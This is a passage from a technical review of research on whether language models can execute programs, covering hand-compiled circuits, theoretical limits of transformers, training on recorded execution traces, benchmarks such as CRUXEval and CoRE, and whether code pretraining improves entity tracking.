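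On sums, differences and products with up to six digits, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B then answered 99.17% correctly and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B answered 100%. The same models reached 42.2% and 61.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on 12,800 examples. The comparison gives the circuits an advantage, because Sah also added 2,555 numbers to each of Qwen's 2,560-number hidden states, while fine-tuning left their size unchanged. The paper is a single-author preprint, so its results need independent confirmation.

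Other projects go beyond arithmetic. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) reports that QwenPU and Qwenputer each compile a processor into Qwen3.5-4B. The paper's own method compiles a small trained network into a larger one. In all three cases a person or a compiler put the exact computation into the weights, so the results are evidence of what the weights can hold but not of what the original model had learned.

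### If the transformer may write intermediate steps

A system is Turing complete if it can perform any computation that a computer could, given unlimited time and memory. Several proofs show that transformers are Turing complete if they can write as much intermediate text as they need. The proofs differ mainly in how much numerical precision they assume.

The usual way to show that a transformer can execute a program exactly is to have it simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer writes one token for each step. Pérez and colleagues gave the original proof in 2021, and Merrill and Sabharwal adapted it to left-to-right transformers in 2024, with some changes to the standard architecture. Early constructions needed very high or unlimited precision, partly because a network may have to distinguish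 positions by numbers such as 1/i, where i is the position. Telling 1/10 from 1/11 takes about seven binary digits, and telling 1/1000 from 1/1001 takes about twenty, so the required precision grows with the length of the text.

Newer proofs need much less. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses attention weights whose precision grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the text's length. For a million tokens this double logarithm is about 4.3, so in practice the precision hardly grows. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of parameters at fixed precision is enough. It also shows that the context window, the stretch of recent text the network can attend to, needs to grow only with the program's memory use, not its running time. A program that runs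 for a billion steps in little memory can therefore use a short window, although the network still has to write out all the steps.

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) reaches a much more negative conclusion about inputs of unlimited length. With finite precision, errors prevent a transformer from simulating some Turing machines. Even with infinite precision, a change to one token has less and less effect as the input grows, so the network eventually fails to respond to it. The paper treats earlier positive results as results about inputs of limited length. The positive and negative results seem to differ in what they allow to grow with the input. Neither has much bearing on programs of ordinary size, which a laptop can run even though its finite memory means it isn't Turing complete either.

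### What a fixed number of layers allows

During a single forward pass, a transformer can't write out intermediate results and read them back. Each layer works only with the previous layer's output, so the number of layers limits how many calculations the network can do in sequence when each needs the previous result. A 32-layer transformer that repeated Loom's eight layers would execute four instructions per pass.

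Circuit complexity, the study of what networks of simple gates can compute, makes this limit precise. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of any length. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input's length, and each gate may take any number of inputs and check whether enough of them are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one forward pass. According to Sah's summary, this holds when the precision of the numbers inside the network grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length and the position encoding is easy to compute.

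TC⁰ includes adding, multiplying and dividing whole numbers of any length, so the theorem does not rule out exact arithmetic in one pass. But it probably rules out some simple programs. The class NC¹ allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, though each gate may take only two inputs. Most researchers believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. David Barrington showed in 1986 that following an arbitrarily long sequence of reorderings of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow arbitrarily many swaps among five variables in one pass, however well it is trained.

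Writing intermediate steps removes this limit. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) reports a proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any circuit with T gates if it can write T intermediate steps.

### Shortcuts

A chain of dependent steps doesn't always need one layer per step, as the running total shows. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, study when this is possible. They consider machines with a fixed, finite set of states. Each input symbol moves the machine from its current state to a new one according to a rule:

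```
q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)
```

Here q_t is the state after step t, σ_t is the symbol at that step and δ is the rule. A shortcut is a family of networks that gives the correct state after every step while its number of layers grows more slowly than the number of steps.

Liu and colleagues prove that there is always a shortcut whose number of layers grows logarithmically with the number of updates. It combines neighbouring updates before applying them to a state, so a million updates need about twenty rounds of combining. Li, Guo and Andreas later found a similar tree in models trained on reorderings.

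The tree construction represents an update by where it sends each state of the machine, so its hidden states need about as many numbers as the machine has states. This is practical for reorderings of five objects, which have 120 states, but not for a single 32-bit variable, which has over four billion. Some updates have a shorter description. For example, adding 2 fifty times is the same as adding 100. But applying `x = x * x + 1` repeatedly produces a longer formula each time, and there is no obvious way to compress it. A network may therefore be able to shortcut a counter but not a program with more complicated updates.

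For many machines, even a fixed number of layers is enough. A single layer can determine whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s, since attention can count the 1s and the feed-forward part can check whether the count is odd. A 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes breaks every machine of finite size into simple components. If these are only counters that wrap round and memories that the input can reset, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate the machine for any number of steps. Machines that include reorderings of five or more objects have other components, and Liu and colleagues prove that no fixed number of layers can simulate them unless TC⁰ equals NC¹.

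Another of their results concerns a robot that moves left or right along a line of cells and stays put when it hits a wall. Two layers are enough to compute the robot's position, whatever the length of the line or the number of moves. The network finds the last time the robot was at either end, without working out its position after each move. No wall has blocked the robot since then, so its position is that end plus the net number of moves. The robot in the Karel programs also turns and meets obstacles, so the result doesn't apply to it directly.

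### What training finds

Liu and colleagues also trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 such machines, using random sequences of 100 symbols labeled with the correct state after each symbol. For every machine, including those with reorderings of five objects, the best of 20 training runs was over 99% accurate on new sequences. Training was unstable, and many runs did worse. Attention heads in some of the trained models resembled the proof's method for finding the last wall, but the researchers did not establish in general which algorithms the models had learned.

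The trained transformers were far from exact outside their training conditions. When the task was to decide whether the number of 1s in a sequence is odd or even, accuracy dropped as the share of 1s moved away from the 50% used in training. A random sequence of 100 symbols almost always contains between 35 and 65 ones, so a network that counts the 1s and then looks up whether the count is even has had almost no training on counts like 80. Accuracy also fell sharply on longer sequences, while LSTMs, an older kind of network that updates its state one symbol at a time, stayed at 100%. LSTMs also did better when the training data showed only some of the states, which is closer to the situation with ordinary code.

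Training can find shortcuts, but a network that has learned one may be right almost always on familiar inputs and unreliable elsewhere, while exact execution has to be correct on unusual inputs too. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* gives a probability of zero that random training produces a transformer able to simulate the Turing machines it considers, if the written steps are limited. Because this result is about inputs of unlimited length, it doesn't rule out a trained model that is right on every program of practical length.

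Giannou and colleagues warn against applying their construction to trained models, since its design has nothing in common with how real language models are trained. Their machine relies on an input with numbered addresses, attention that picks out a single column, and a layer devoted to removing errors. Training rewards these features only if they help predict the next token. The construction does suggest looking for a program counter in trained models. If a model kept one, researchers could overwrite it in the hidden state, and the model should continue from another line of the program.

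The limits on a single pass are an equally poor explanation of why trained models fail, because they concern inputs that grow without bound, and the models in earlier sections failed on very short ones. If each layer did one round of combining, a 28-layer network could in principle combine over 200 million updates of a machine with few states. Yet the pretrained models that Jin, Deng and Wang tested lost track of variable assignments after a few lines. A small trained adjustment at one layer of Qwen3-8B largely fixed this, so at least in that case the model had not failed for lack of layers.

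## Execution written out as text

A model that can't run a program in one forward pass may be able to run it over many passes if it writes down each intermediate value, for example that `total` is 3, then 8, then 14, and reads each one back. Its hidden states then no longer have to carry the program state from line to line, because the model can retrieve it from the text through attention.

Writing execution out as text matters to all three views. Bender and Koller's argument concerns a learner that never sees a program run, so a model trained on recorded runs can't refute it, however well it performs. The recognition view may hold when a model answers immediately but fail when the same model writes out the steps. Jin and Rinard claim that a network can work out states that its training text omits, but a full written trace includes every state.

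### Predicting what a program returns

In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained LSTMs to read short programs one character at a time and write the output without any intermediate text. They used only programs that can run in a single pass from left to right with a fixed amount of memory. With a training schedule that mixed easy and hard examples, a network learned to add two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy.

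In 2021, Nye and colleagues had a transformer write out its intermediate steps, which they called a scratchpad. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), they trained it to predict the lines Python executes and the intermediate states, and this worked better than predicting a function's output directly.

CRUXEval, which Gu and colleagues published in 2024, has become a standard test of output prediction. Each question gives a short Python function and a call whose result the model has to fill in:

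```python
def f(s):
    return s + "a"

assert f("x9j") == ??
```

The answer here is `"x9ja"`. In the original paper, GPT-4 with written reasoning had the best result, at 81%. The strongest models that Spiess and colleagues tested scored above 99%, so the benchmark no longer separates them. Newer tests use longer programs or check more than the output.

### Training on recorded runs

In *CWM*, Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) describe Meta's Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They argue that a model trained on code as text learns what code looks like but not what it does. They therefore added recordings of real Python runs partway through training. The recordings cover more than 120 million functions with automatically generated inputs, contest solutions, and the unit tests of over 21,000 projects.

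For the summing function with the input `[3, 5, 6]`, a recording would look roughly like this, with spaces in place of the format's special markers. Two dots mean a value hasn't changed.

```
values before the line          line that runs next
nums: [3, 5, 6]                 def add_up(nums):
nums: ..                        total = 0
nums: ..  total: 0              for n in nums:
nums: ..  total: ..  n: 3       total = total + n
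nums: ..  total: 3   n: ..      for n in nums:
nums: ..  total: ..  n: 5       total = total + n
nums: ..  total: 8   n: ..      for n in nums:
nums: ..  total: ..  n: 6       total = total + n
nums: ..  total: 14  n: ..      for n in nums:
nums: ..  total: ..  n: ..      return total
                                returns 14
```

The model learns to predict both columns. The 8 is now a token that the training objective rewards directly.

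Copet and colleagues tested the finished model on CRUXEval in four ways:

| What the model writes before its answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing, in the trace format | 58.1% |
| Nothing, with an ordinary prompt | 66.6% |
| The full trace | 87.7% |
| Free reasoning in prose | 94.3% |

Even after that practice, the model got a third of these short functions wrong when it had to answer immediately. Free reasoning was the most accurate, but it took 1,164 tokens on average, compared with 497 for a trace. Free reasoning gained its advantage in the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct results. Before that stage, the model was right 83.3% of the time with reasoning and 87.3% with a trace.

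On CRUXEval, 96.9% of the predicted states and 96.5% of the predicted lines in the traces were exactly right. A trace has about twenty steps, judging by its length, so if errors were independent, nearly half of all traces would contain one. But the model gave the right output for 88% of the functions, so most of its mistakes must either fall in a few traces or not affect the output.

To measure what the recordings contributed, Copet and colleagues trained smaller, 8-billion-parameter versions with and without them. Adding the recordings raised accuracy on CRUXEval outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%. The improvement did not carry over to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, where the scores were 18.6% without the recordings and 18.4% with them.

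### How written traces go wrong

*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) classifies the errors of Meta's model. The model's traces exceeded the 8,000-token limit on 0.8% of CRUXEval programs and 4.1% of HumanEval programs. Strings made up 73% of the wrong answers on CRUXEval but only 46% of all outputs.

He then nested simple functions inside one another, keeping the programs' structure the same while varying the type of data. At a depth of five, the model was right on all 70 programs that used numbers, lists, sets and other non-string types. On strings, its accuracy fell from 75% at a depth of two to 25% at a depth of five, although it was right 95.3% of the time when given the same functions one at a time. If it made independent mistakes at that rate, it would be right 79% of the time at a depth of five.

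Rahmani attributes the failures on string functions to the way models split text into tokens. The separator `-.` is one token by itself, but the string `a-.-.b` splits into tokens that don't include it, so a model that has to cut the string at the separator can't find it by matching tokens. This is plausible, but tokenization is probably not the whole explanation. The string functions also look harder than the others, which include adding a zero to a list and doubling a number. And when he rewrote failing programs so that the trace showed more intermediate values and compared single characters, accuracy on the nested string functions rose by only three to five points.

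His test of long runs uses programs that repeatedly reorder five variables, a kind of update that a fixed number of layers probably can't follow for arbitrarily long. The programs have up to 128 lines such as `a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d`. The model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, usually because it had written down the wrong line to run next. In an example with three variables, `a`, `b` and `c` held 6, 8 and 6, and the next line was `a, b, c = b, a, c`, which gives 8, 6 and 6. The model instead wrote a line that began `a, b, c = c, a, b`, followed by the values 6, 6 and 8, which are correct for the line it wrote.

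When Rahmani supplied the correct line at every step and the model produced only the values, the model was right in 90% of runs of 128 lines, or about one mistake in 1,200 updates. It could update the state almost perfectly but lost track of its position among 128 similar lines. Giannou and colleagues' hand-built machine tracks its position with a program counter, while the trace format has no line numbers.

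### Simulating a program before submitting it

Models can also use predicted outputs to check their own code. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026) first used a language model to rewrite recorded traces as about 80 million explanations in English. Adding these explanations to the training data of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model raised its score on CRUXEval from 48.5% to 75.5%. The paper then applied reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a correctly predicted output and −1 for a wrong one.

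The researchers applied this to programming contests, where a problem usually comes with a few sample tests. In one method, the model writes several solutions, predicts what each would print for the sample inputs, and submits the one predicted to pass the most tests. In the other, it predicts the outputs of a single solution, compares them with the expected outputs, and either submits the solution or revises it.

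In one problem, the task is to decide whether someone could end up with the string t by typing the string s and pressing backspace instead of some of the letters. The model's first program did not handle pressing backspace when nothing had been typed. The model simulated this program on a sample whose correct answer is "YES" and predicted that it would output "NO". While looking for the cause, the model found the missing case and corrected the program.

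The table shows the share of problems that versions of Meta's model solved on two collections.

| Feedback on the model's programs | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Outputs that the model predicts | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Outputs from real runs | 65.3% | 63.8% |

Simulating the code raised scores about half as much as running it. On CodeContests, revisions repaired 10.4% of all solutions and broke 5.0%. The gain depends on the training, since the same procedure lowered Qwen3-32B's CodeContests score by 10.6 points without it. Maimon and colleagues report that untrained models struggled to predict the outputs and ignored the feedback. Even their trained models have trouble with heavy calculation, such as multiplying large numbers.

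### Questions about the steps in between

*CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests intermediate states as well as outputs. It has 255 programs, several for each of 60 problems, and 243 questions about values during a run. A typical question concerns a loop that replaces each number after the first in `[1, 5, 9]` with `(arr[i] * factor + arr[i-1]) % 10`. With a factor of 2, the second number becomes 1, because 5 × 2 + 1 is 11 and its last digit is 1.

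The next table compares a model's average score on the questions about states with the share of problems for which it correctly predicted every output of every program.

| Model | All outputs, direct | States, direct | All outputs, step by step | States, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 19.0% | 87.9% | 64.9% |
| o3 | 83.5% | 9.7% | 82.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude 4.5 | 65.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% | 64.2% |
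| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0% | 68.0% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Claude 3.7 | 12.1% | 61.9% | 56.0% | 63.0% |

Gao and colleagues call the pattern in GPT-5's direct answers superficial execution, meaning correct outputs without correct intermediate states. They don't report how often the two occur together, but their combined score allows an estimate. For each problem, it is the score on states if every output was right, and zero otherwise. Dividing its average by the share of problems with every output right gives the average score on states for just those problems:

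```
direct:         15.93 / 84.62 = 18.8%
step by step:   55.75 / 87.91 = 63.4%
```

Even where GPT-5 predicted every output correctly, it got about 81% of the questions about program states wrong when answering directly and 37% wrong when working step by step.

These figures are weaker evidence of guessing than they look. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5 did no worse on states in the problems where it got some output wrong, scoring about 20% with direct prompts and 76% with step-by-step prompts. If correct outputs came from following the program, output and state scores should rise and fall together. Claude 3.7 had by far the worst outputs in the table with direct prompts, yet it answered three times as many state questions as GPT-5. This suggests that the direct prompt, which was written for output prediction, suited some models badly. With step-by-step prompts, seven of the eight models scored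 between 63% and 68% on states, however good their outputs were. Ambiguous questions could cause this shared limit, since "the value in the second pass" may mean the value before or after an update.

Gao and colleagues also found that models usually predicted outputs best for programs written by models of their own family, even though all the programs for a given problem do the same thing. This result fits the recognition view better.

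*The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat et al., 2026) tests a model's understanding of execution with two tasks. The model first predicts which lines run for a given input, then changes the input so that a particular skipped branch runs. In the summing loop over even numbers, for example, the addition never runs on the input `[3, 5]`, but it would if the 5 were changed to a 4. Across 445 such pairs of tasks and 13 models, doing well on one task didn't guarantee doing well on the other. The second task is useful because the model can't solve it just by writing out the original run, and has to work out what the condition requires.

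### What a correct trace reveals about the network

When a model writes the next state, the previous values and the line to run are already in the text. For `total = total + n` with values 3 and 5, the network only has to find two numbers and add them. Rahmani's result with supplied lines shows that a trained network can do such updates very reliably. This is good evidence that it has learned what those lines do, because it couldn't get the running totals just by recognising that a loop adds up a list. But it doesn't show that the network can do two successive updates in one pass, and the drop from 87.7% to 66.6% when Meta's model skips the trace suggests that it often can't.

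A written trace is weaker evidence of step-by-step execution when each step covers more work. Splitting a string at a separator takes one line of Python, so the network has to do the whole operation without writing anything in between. Traces in prose can leave out more. One of Maimon and colleagues' training examples describes the first three passes of a loop, then lists the other seven results after the phrase "Continuing in the same way". A model that learns to write like this may execute a few passes and fill in the rest by recognising the pattern.

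A model may write a correct trace without using it to produce the answer. Meta's model answered 87.7% of the questions correctly with a trace and 66.6% without one, so it needed the trace to get at least 21 of every 100 questions right. On many of the others, it could have answered correctly without a trace, so a correct trace there may have contributed nothing.

Training on prose traces can teach a model to combine wrong steps with right answers. Maimon and colleagues discarded an explanation only if its final output was wrong. In one explanation they kept, a list's running value increases by 1 at each step, when it actually stays at 1 throughout, but the final result is correct. Their reinforcement learning also rewards only the output, so it doesn't penalise such errors. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had found similar combinations in the models they tested.

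Researchers can test this link by editing the written text, much as they edit hidden states. For example, they can change the 8 in the summing program's trace to 9. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning on a range of question-answering tasks. The models' answers depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and very little in others.

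Rahmani's long runs come close to such a test for code. After Meta's model copied a wrong line, the values it wrote next followed from that line and not from the program. When he supplied the correct lines, the final answers became correct. In those runs, the model was computing its answer from the trace.

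## Does training on code improve state tracking in ordinary language?

Training on recorded program runs made Meta's code model much better at predicting what short functions return, but not at repairing real software, so gains from training on execution may not transfer widely to other tasks. A bolder claim is that training on ordinary code, without recorded runs, helps a model understand prose by improving entity tracking, the ability to follow how the properties of things change through a text. For example, to follow a recipe that mixes eggs, sugar and flour into a batter, a model must recognize that a later sentence about the batter is also about the flour.

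The hypothesis that training on code improves state tracking comes from *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023). Kim and Schuster tested Flan-T5, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and found that only the GPT-3.5 models, which OpenAI had trained on large amounts of code, could track entities. They suggested that writing a correct next line of a program requires knowing what its variables hold at that point, so code may give a model a stronger incentive to track state than prose does. But OpenAI has said little about how GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 differ, so code was only one possible cause.

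### Objects in boxes

Kim and Schuster's test is a description of seven boxes followed by operations that change their contents. Here is a version with four boxes:

> Box 0 contains the key, Box 1 contains the cup and the map, Box 2 contains the coin, Box 3 contains the lamp. Remove the key from Box 0. Put the pen into Box 0. Move the map from Box 1 to Box 2.

The model has to state what each box contains at the end. The last row of the table counts the operations that affect each box.

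| After | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| description | key | cup, map | coin | lamp |
| `Remove` | nothing | cup, map | coin | lamp |
| `Put` | pen | cup, map | coin | lamp |
| `Move` (the answer) | pen | cup | coin, map | lamp |
| Operations | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row before the last is effectively a program state, and one could write the whole text as Python, with lines such as `box0.remove("key")`.

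A model can answer the question about Box 3 by copying the first sentence. Averaging such questions with the rest hides a model's failures. Llama 7B, for example, was right about 97.9% of the untouched boxes and 4.3% of the changed ones, for an overall score of 28.7%. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) reports that an influential probing result of 2021 had the same flaw. Its probes seemed to decode the states of entities, but most of their accuracy came from trivial cases.

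Changed boxes also need a stricter baseline than chance. Kim and Schuster's baseline picks up to three objects at random from those the text mentions together with the box. For Box 1 it would pick only from the cup and the map, so it is often right without tracking anything.

### Base models and their code-trained versions

In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested whether training on code improves state tracking. They compared open models with versions of the same models trained further on code. Each prompt contained two worked examples followed by one to twelve operations.

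| Base and code model | Parameters | Gain from code on changed boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Code Llama | 7 billion | small; neither model beats the baseline |
| Llama 2, Code Llama | 13 billion | clear |
| Llama 2, Code Llama | 70 billion | clear |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-Coder | 7 billion | clear |
| Gemma, CodeGemma | 8 billion | small; neither beats the baseline after more than two operations |

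Two of the five model pairs hardly improved with code training, although Kim and colleagues conclude that the improvements are consistent across model families and sizes. The amount of code may explain part of the difference. At 7 billion parameters, DeepSeek-Coder, with 2 trillion tokens of additional training, improved clearly, while Code Llama, with 500 billion, did not. Size seems to matter too, because the same 500 billion tokens helped the larger Llama models. Five pairs are too few to show how much code or how many parameters a model needs.

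The same kind of comparison was run for mathematics, another highly structured kind of text. FLoat, a version of Llama 7B trained further on arithmetic, gave the right contents for 5.9% of changed boxes, compared with 4.3% for the original, and neither model beat the baseline. A version of Mistral trained on solutions to maths problems mostly did worse than the original. Llemma 34B, which is Code Llama trained further on mathematics, scored 47.9%, compared with 45.5% for Code Llama.

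Alignment training, which makes a model more useful in conversation, helped base models, especially small ones, but had no consistent effect on models already trained on code. The best score on changed boxes was 64.9%, from the 70-billion-parameter Code Llama with instruction training, even though each answer needs only a few simple updates.

### More code or just more training?

Each code model in these pairs starts from its base model and is trained on hundreds of billions more tokens, so any improvement could come from the extra training rather than from code. The natural control would be a third model, trained from the same base on an equal amount of prose, but Kim and colleagues had no such model.

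The mathematics models can't take its place. The Mistral model's mathematics data fill 1.5 gigabytes, which at about four characters per token is less than a thousandth of Code Llama's 500 billion tokens. DeepSeek-Math was trained on 120 billion tokens of mathematics, but its developers started from a model already trained on code. Kim and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that only some of the models were trained on mathematics in the form of instructions.

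The wording of the task is another possible cause. Numbered containers and short commands look more like a program than a conversation, so code training might teach a model to read this kind of text without improving its understanding of stories. Smaller models often left out boxes, so Kim and colleagues forced every answer into the required format. This removed one version of the problem, but it can't remove an advantage in reading the question.

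Prompts can greatly affect accuracy on these tests. In a similar test by Tang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 28.8% of questions about boxes with one operation when it had to continue the bare text, and 91.3% after two worked examples. This is partly because the bare text ended with "contains the", which leaves no natural way to say that a box is empty. Comparing two models under a single prompt may therefore measure how well each handles that prompt.

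### Varying the share of code from the start

Training models from scratch on different mixtures of text and code avoids the problem of unequal training. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) trained 374-million-parameter models this way on mixtures of English web pages and GitHub code, with five random seeds for each mixture.

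In their first setting, each model reads 132 billion tokens, of which code makes up between 0% and 90%. More code then means less English, so a loss could come from missing English. Their second setting keeps the English at 132 billion tokens and adds code on top. If m is the share of code, the total is

```
total tokens = English tokens / (1 − m)
```

At m = 0.5, the model is trained on 264 billion tokens, half of them code. For each of these mixtures, Petty and colleagues also trained a model on the same total number of tokens, all of them English. The pairs of existing models lack this control.

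Code helped when the output had a formal structure. One task turns a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into an expression like `eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = cake)` and tests the model on unseen combinations. On the harder ones, the fitted line for the second setting rises by 16.5 points between no code and only code, or about eight points over the range tested. Models trained with code also did better on these combinations than models trained with the same amount of extra English. The fitted line for balanced brackets rises by only 4.9 points, so tidier notation probably explains only a small part of the gain. Petty and colleagues attribute the improvement to assigning words the right roles. Arithmetic, including multiplication, improved too, though in the first setting the benefit peaked when code made up 40% to 50% of the data.

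Training on more code made models worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, recognising what a speaker implies, finding the shared meaning of word parts, and general knowledge. On the harder passive sentences, training on extra English gave better results than training on extra code.

In Petty and colleagues' test on multiple-choice questions, training on code significantly increased the spread of results across tasks (p = 0.0002) and raised the upper quartile (p = 0.006), but did not significantly change the average. This is narrower than their claim that code tends to improve performance in aggregate. On this evidence, a developer can't expect code to help with an arbitrary task, and none of the tasks Petty and colleagues single out is entity tracking.

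Other studies that vary the training data differ on which tasks gain. According to Kim and colleagues, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that adding code improved results on bAbI, a set of questions about very simple stories in which people move around and carry things. This is perhaps the closest result to entity tracking. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), 1-billion-parameter models trained on a larger share of code scored lower on two tests of everyday physical situations (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77) but somewhat higher on questions about social situations. The paper warns that results at this scale may not extend to larger models. Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), who also kept the total amount of data fixed, found losses on world knowledge and, above 25% code, on natural-language tasks.

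Even if training on code clearly improved state tracking, that wouldn't show which property of code caused the improvement. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes to test this by altering the training code, for example by removing whitespace, shuffling comments or having another model rewrite programs as pseudocode. For entity tracking, the useful alteration would be to shuffle the statements, which keeps the vocabulary and most of the layout but destroys the sequence of program states. If code helps because it makes a model track variables, shuffled programs should help much less.

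### Stories instead of boxes

Drożdż and Heilbron suspected that the boxes task had made tracking look harder than it is. They wrote templates for short stories in which someone tidies a room and moves up to four objects between places such as a drawer and a bag. In the main test for models, each story has two possible continuations, one where the character later picks up an object from where it is and one where they pick it up from somewhere else. A model passes if it gives the right continuation the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

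Pythia, a family of open models, scored 53.5% at 70 million parameters and 89.6% at 12 billion. The 48 human participants, who had 40 seconds to read each story, chose correctly 79.3% of the time after exclusions for low accuracy. Drożdż and Heilbron report that the 410-million-parameter Pythia, trained on about 300 billion tokens of mostly ordinary text, reached the human level. Replacing the objects with invented words or with unlikely ones, such as a volcano or happiness, changed accuracy by at most three points, so the models weren't relying on which objects usually go in which containers.

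This test is much easier than the box task. A model compares two sentences instead of listing the exact contents of a box, and some of the wrong sentences have an obvious flaw. In one example, the character puts a photo into a bag, and in the wrong continuation she takes it out of a drawer the story never mentioned. A model that simply prefers words it has already seen would choose correctly. That preference doesn't always work on the harder stories, and smaller models did worse on them, but the 410-million-parameter model's result is weak evidence that it tracks state through several changes.

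The study still weakens the original hypothesis, because it shows how much the apparent need for code depends on the test. Instruction training similarly raised OLMo 2 models' scores by up to 52.4 points when they answered the same questions in their own words, but not when they chose between continuations. On that test, the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Code training could likewise help a model express what it can already work out.

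Pythia and OLMo 2 were both trained on some code, so the results don't show that tracking develops without it. Drożdż and Heilbron say a comparison with models trained only on text is still missing.

### A stronger circuit or a new one?

If further training improves tracking, the network might acquire a new method or get better at one it already has. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compares Llama 7B with three versions that had extra training. The task is simpler, with seven boxes and no operations, so the model only has to find the object that the text places in a given box.

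They first looked for the attention heads that do this in Llama 7B and found 72, in four groups. The first group gathers information at the earlier mention of the box about that part of the text. The second group carries it to the mention of the box in the question, and the third passes it to the last token. The fourth group uses this information to attend to the right object and copy its name.

The middle groups of heads mainly pass along the object's position. Suppose the boxes in one text hold a key, a cup and a coin, in that order, and the question is about the third box. In another text, the boxes hold a pen, a map and a lamp, and the question is about the first. If researchers copy the outputs of these heads from the first text into the second, the model tends to answer "lamp", the third object in the second text, rather than "coin".

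Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in each of the four models, replacing the outputs of all other heads with their averages. Guessing among the seven objects would give 14% accuracy.

| Model | Extra training | Full model | The 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat 7B | arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat 7B | arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

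The heads found in the original model account for most of what the trained versions do. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models separately, they found larger circuits of 175 heads that roughly contain the original one, with the added heads doing the same jobs. They also copied the outputs of an arithmetic model's object-fetching heads into Llama 7B, which was enough to raise it to the arithmetic model's accuracy. So the extra training seems to have strengthened and enlarged an existing circuit.

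However, none of these models had extra training on code, and looking up the contents of an unchanged box is only the first part of tracking. FLoat gained 16 points on this task but less than two on the changed boxes in Kim and colleagues' test, so a better lookup circuit evidently isn't enough for better tracking.

For code models, the closest evidence comes from Tang and colleagues' study of CodeLlama-13B. When an operation puts a new object into a box, the model retrieves it much as it retrieves an object from the opening description. Many of the heads used late in retrieval are the same, and the same directions of the hidden state carry the position. This fits the idea of an extended lookup circuit, but Tang and colleagues didn't examine Llama 2 13B, the model from which Meta made CodeLlama. Comparing the two would show what code training changed, and nobody appears to have published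 that comparison.

CodeLlama's removal tag is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Tang and colleagues tested texts that remove a peach from Box 1 and then put it into Box 0. CodeLlama-13B left the peach out of Box 0 in 62% of cases. Programs often delete a value and set it again later, so a model that applied variable tracking learned from code to ordinary language should handle this easily. Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model, made the mistake in only 1% of cases, though it is also more than five times as large.

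### Current models

Base and code models have become harder to compare, because developers now routinely include code in the training data of general models. Given two worked examples, Llama 3.1 70B got 73.7% of boxes right after two operations and 57.3% after seven. CodeLlama-13B scored 12.3% and 6.9% on the same questions. Tang and colleagues worded the descriptions differently from Kim and colleagues, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier best of 64.9%. Still, a general model of 2024 clearly no longer needed a special code version to do well.

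On the short stories, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were nearly perfect at every level of difficulty, which leaves almost no room for code to improve the score. Neither result isolates the effect of the code in the models' training data, and there seems to be no controlled comparison for the strongest systems of 2026. Researchers could provide one by repeating Petty and colleagues' second setting with larger models and scoring them on boxes whose contents changed as well as on stories.
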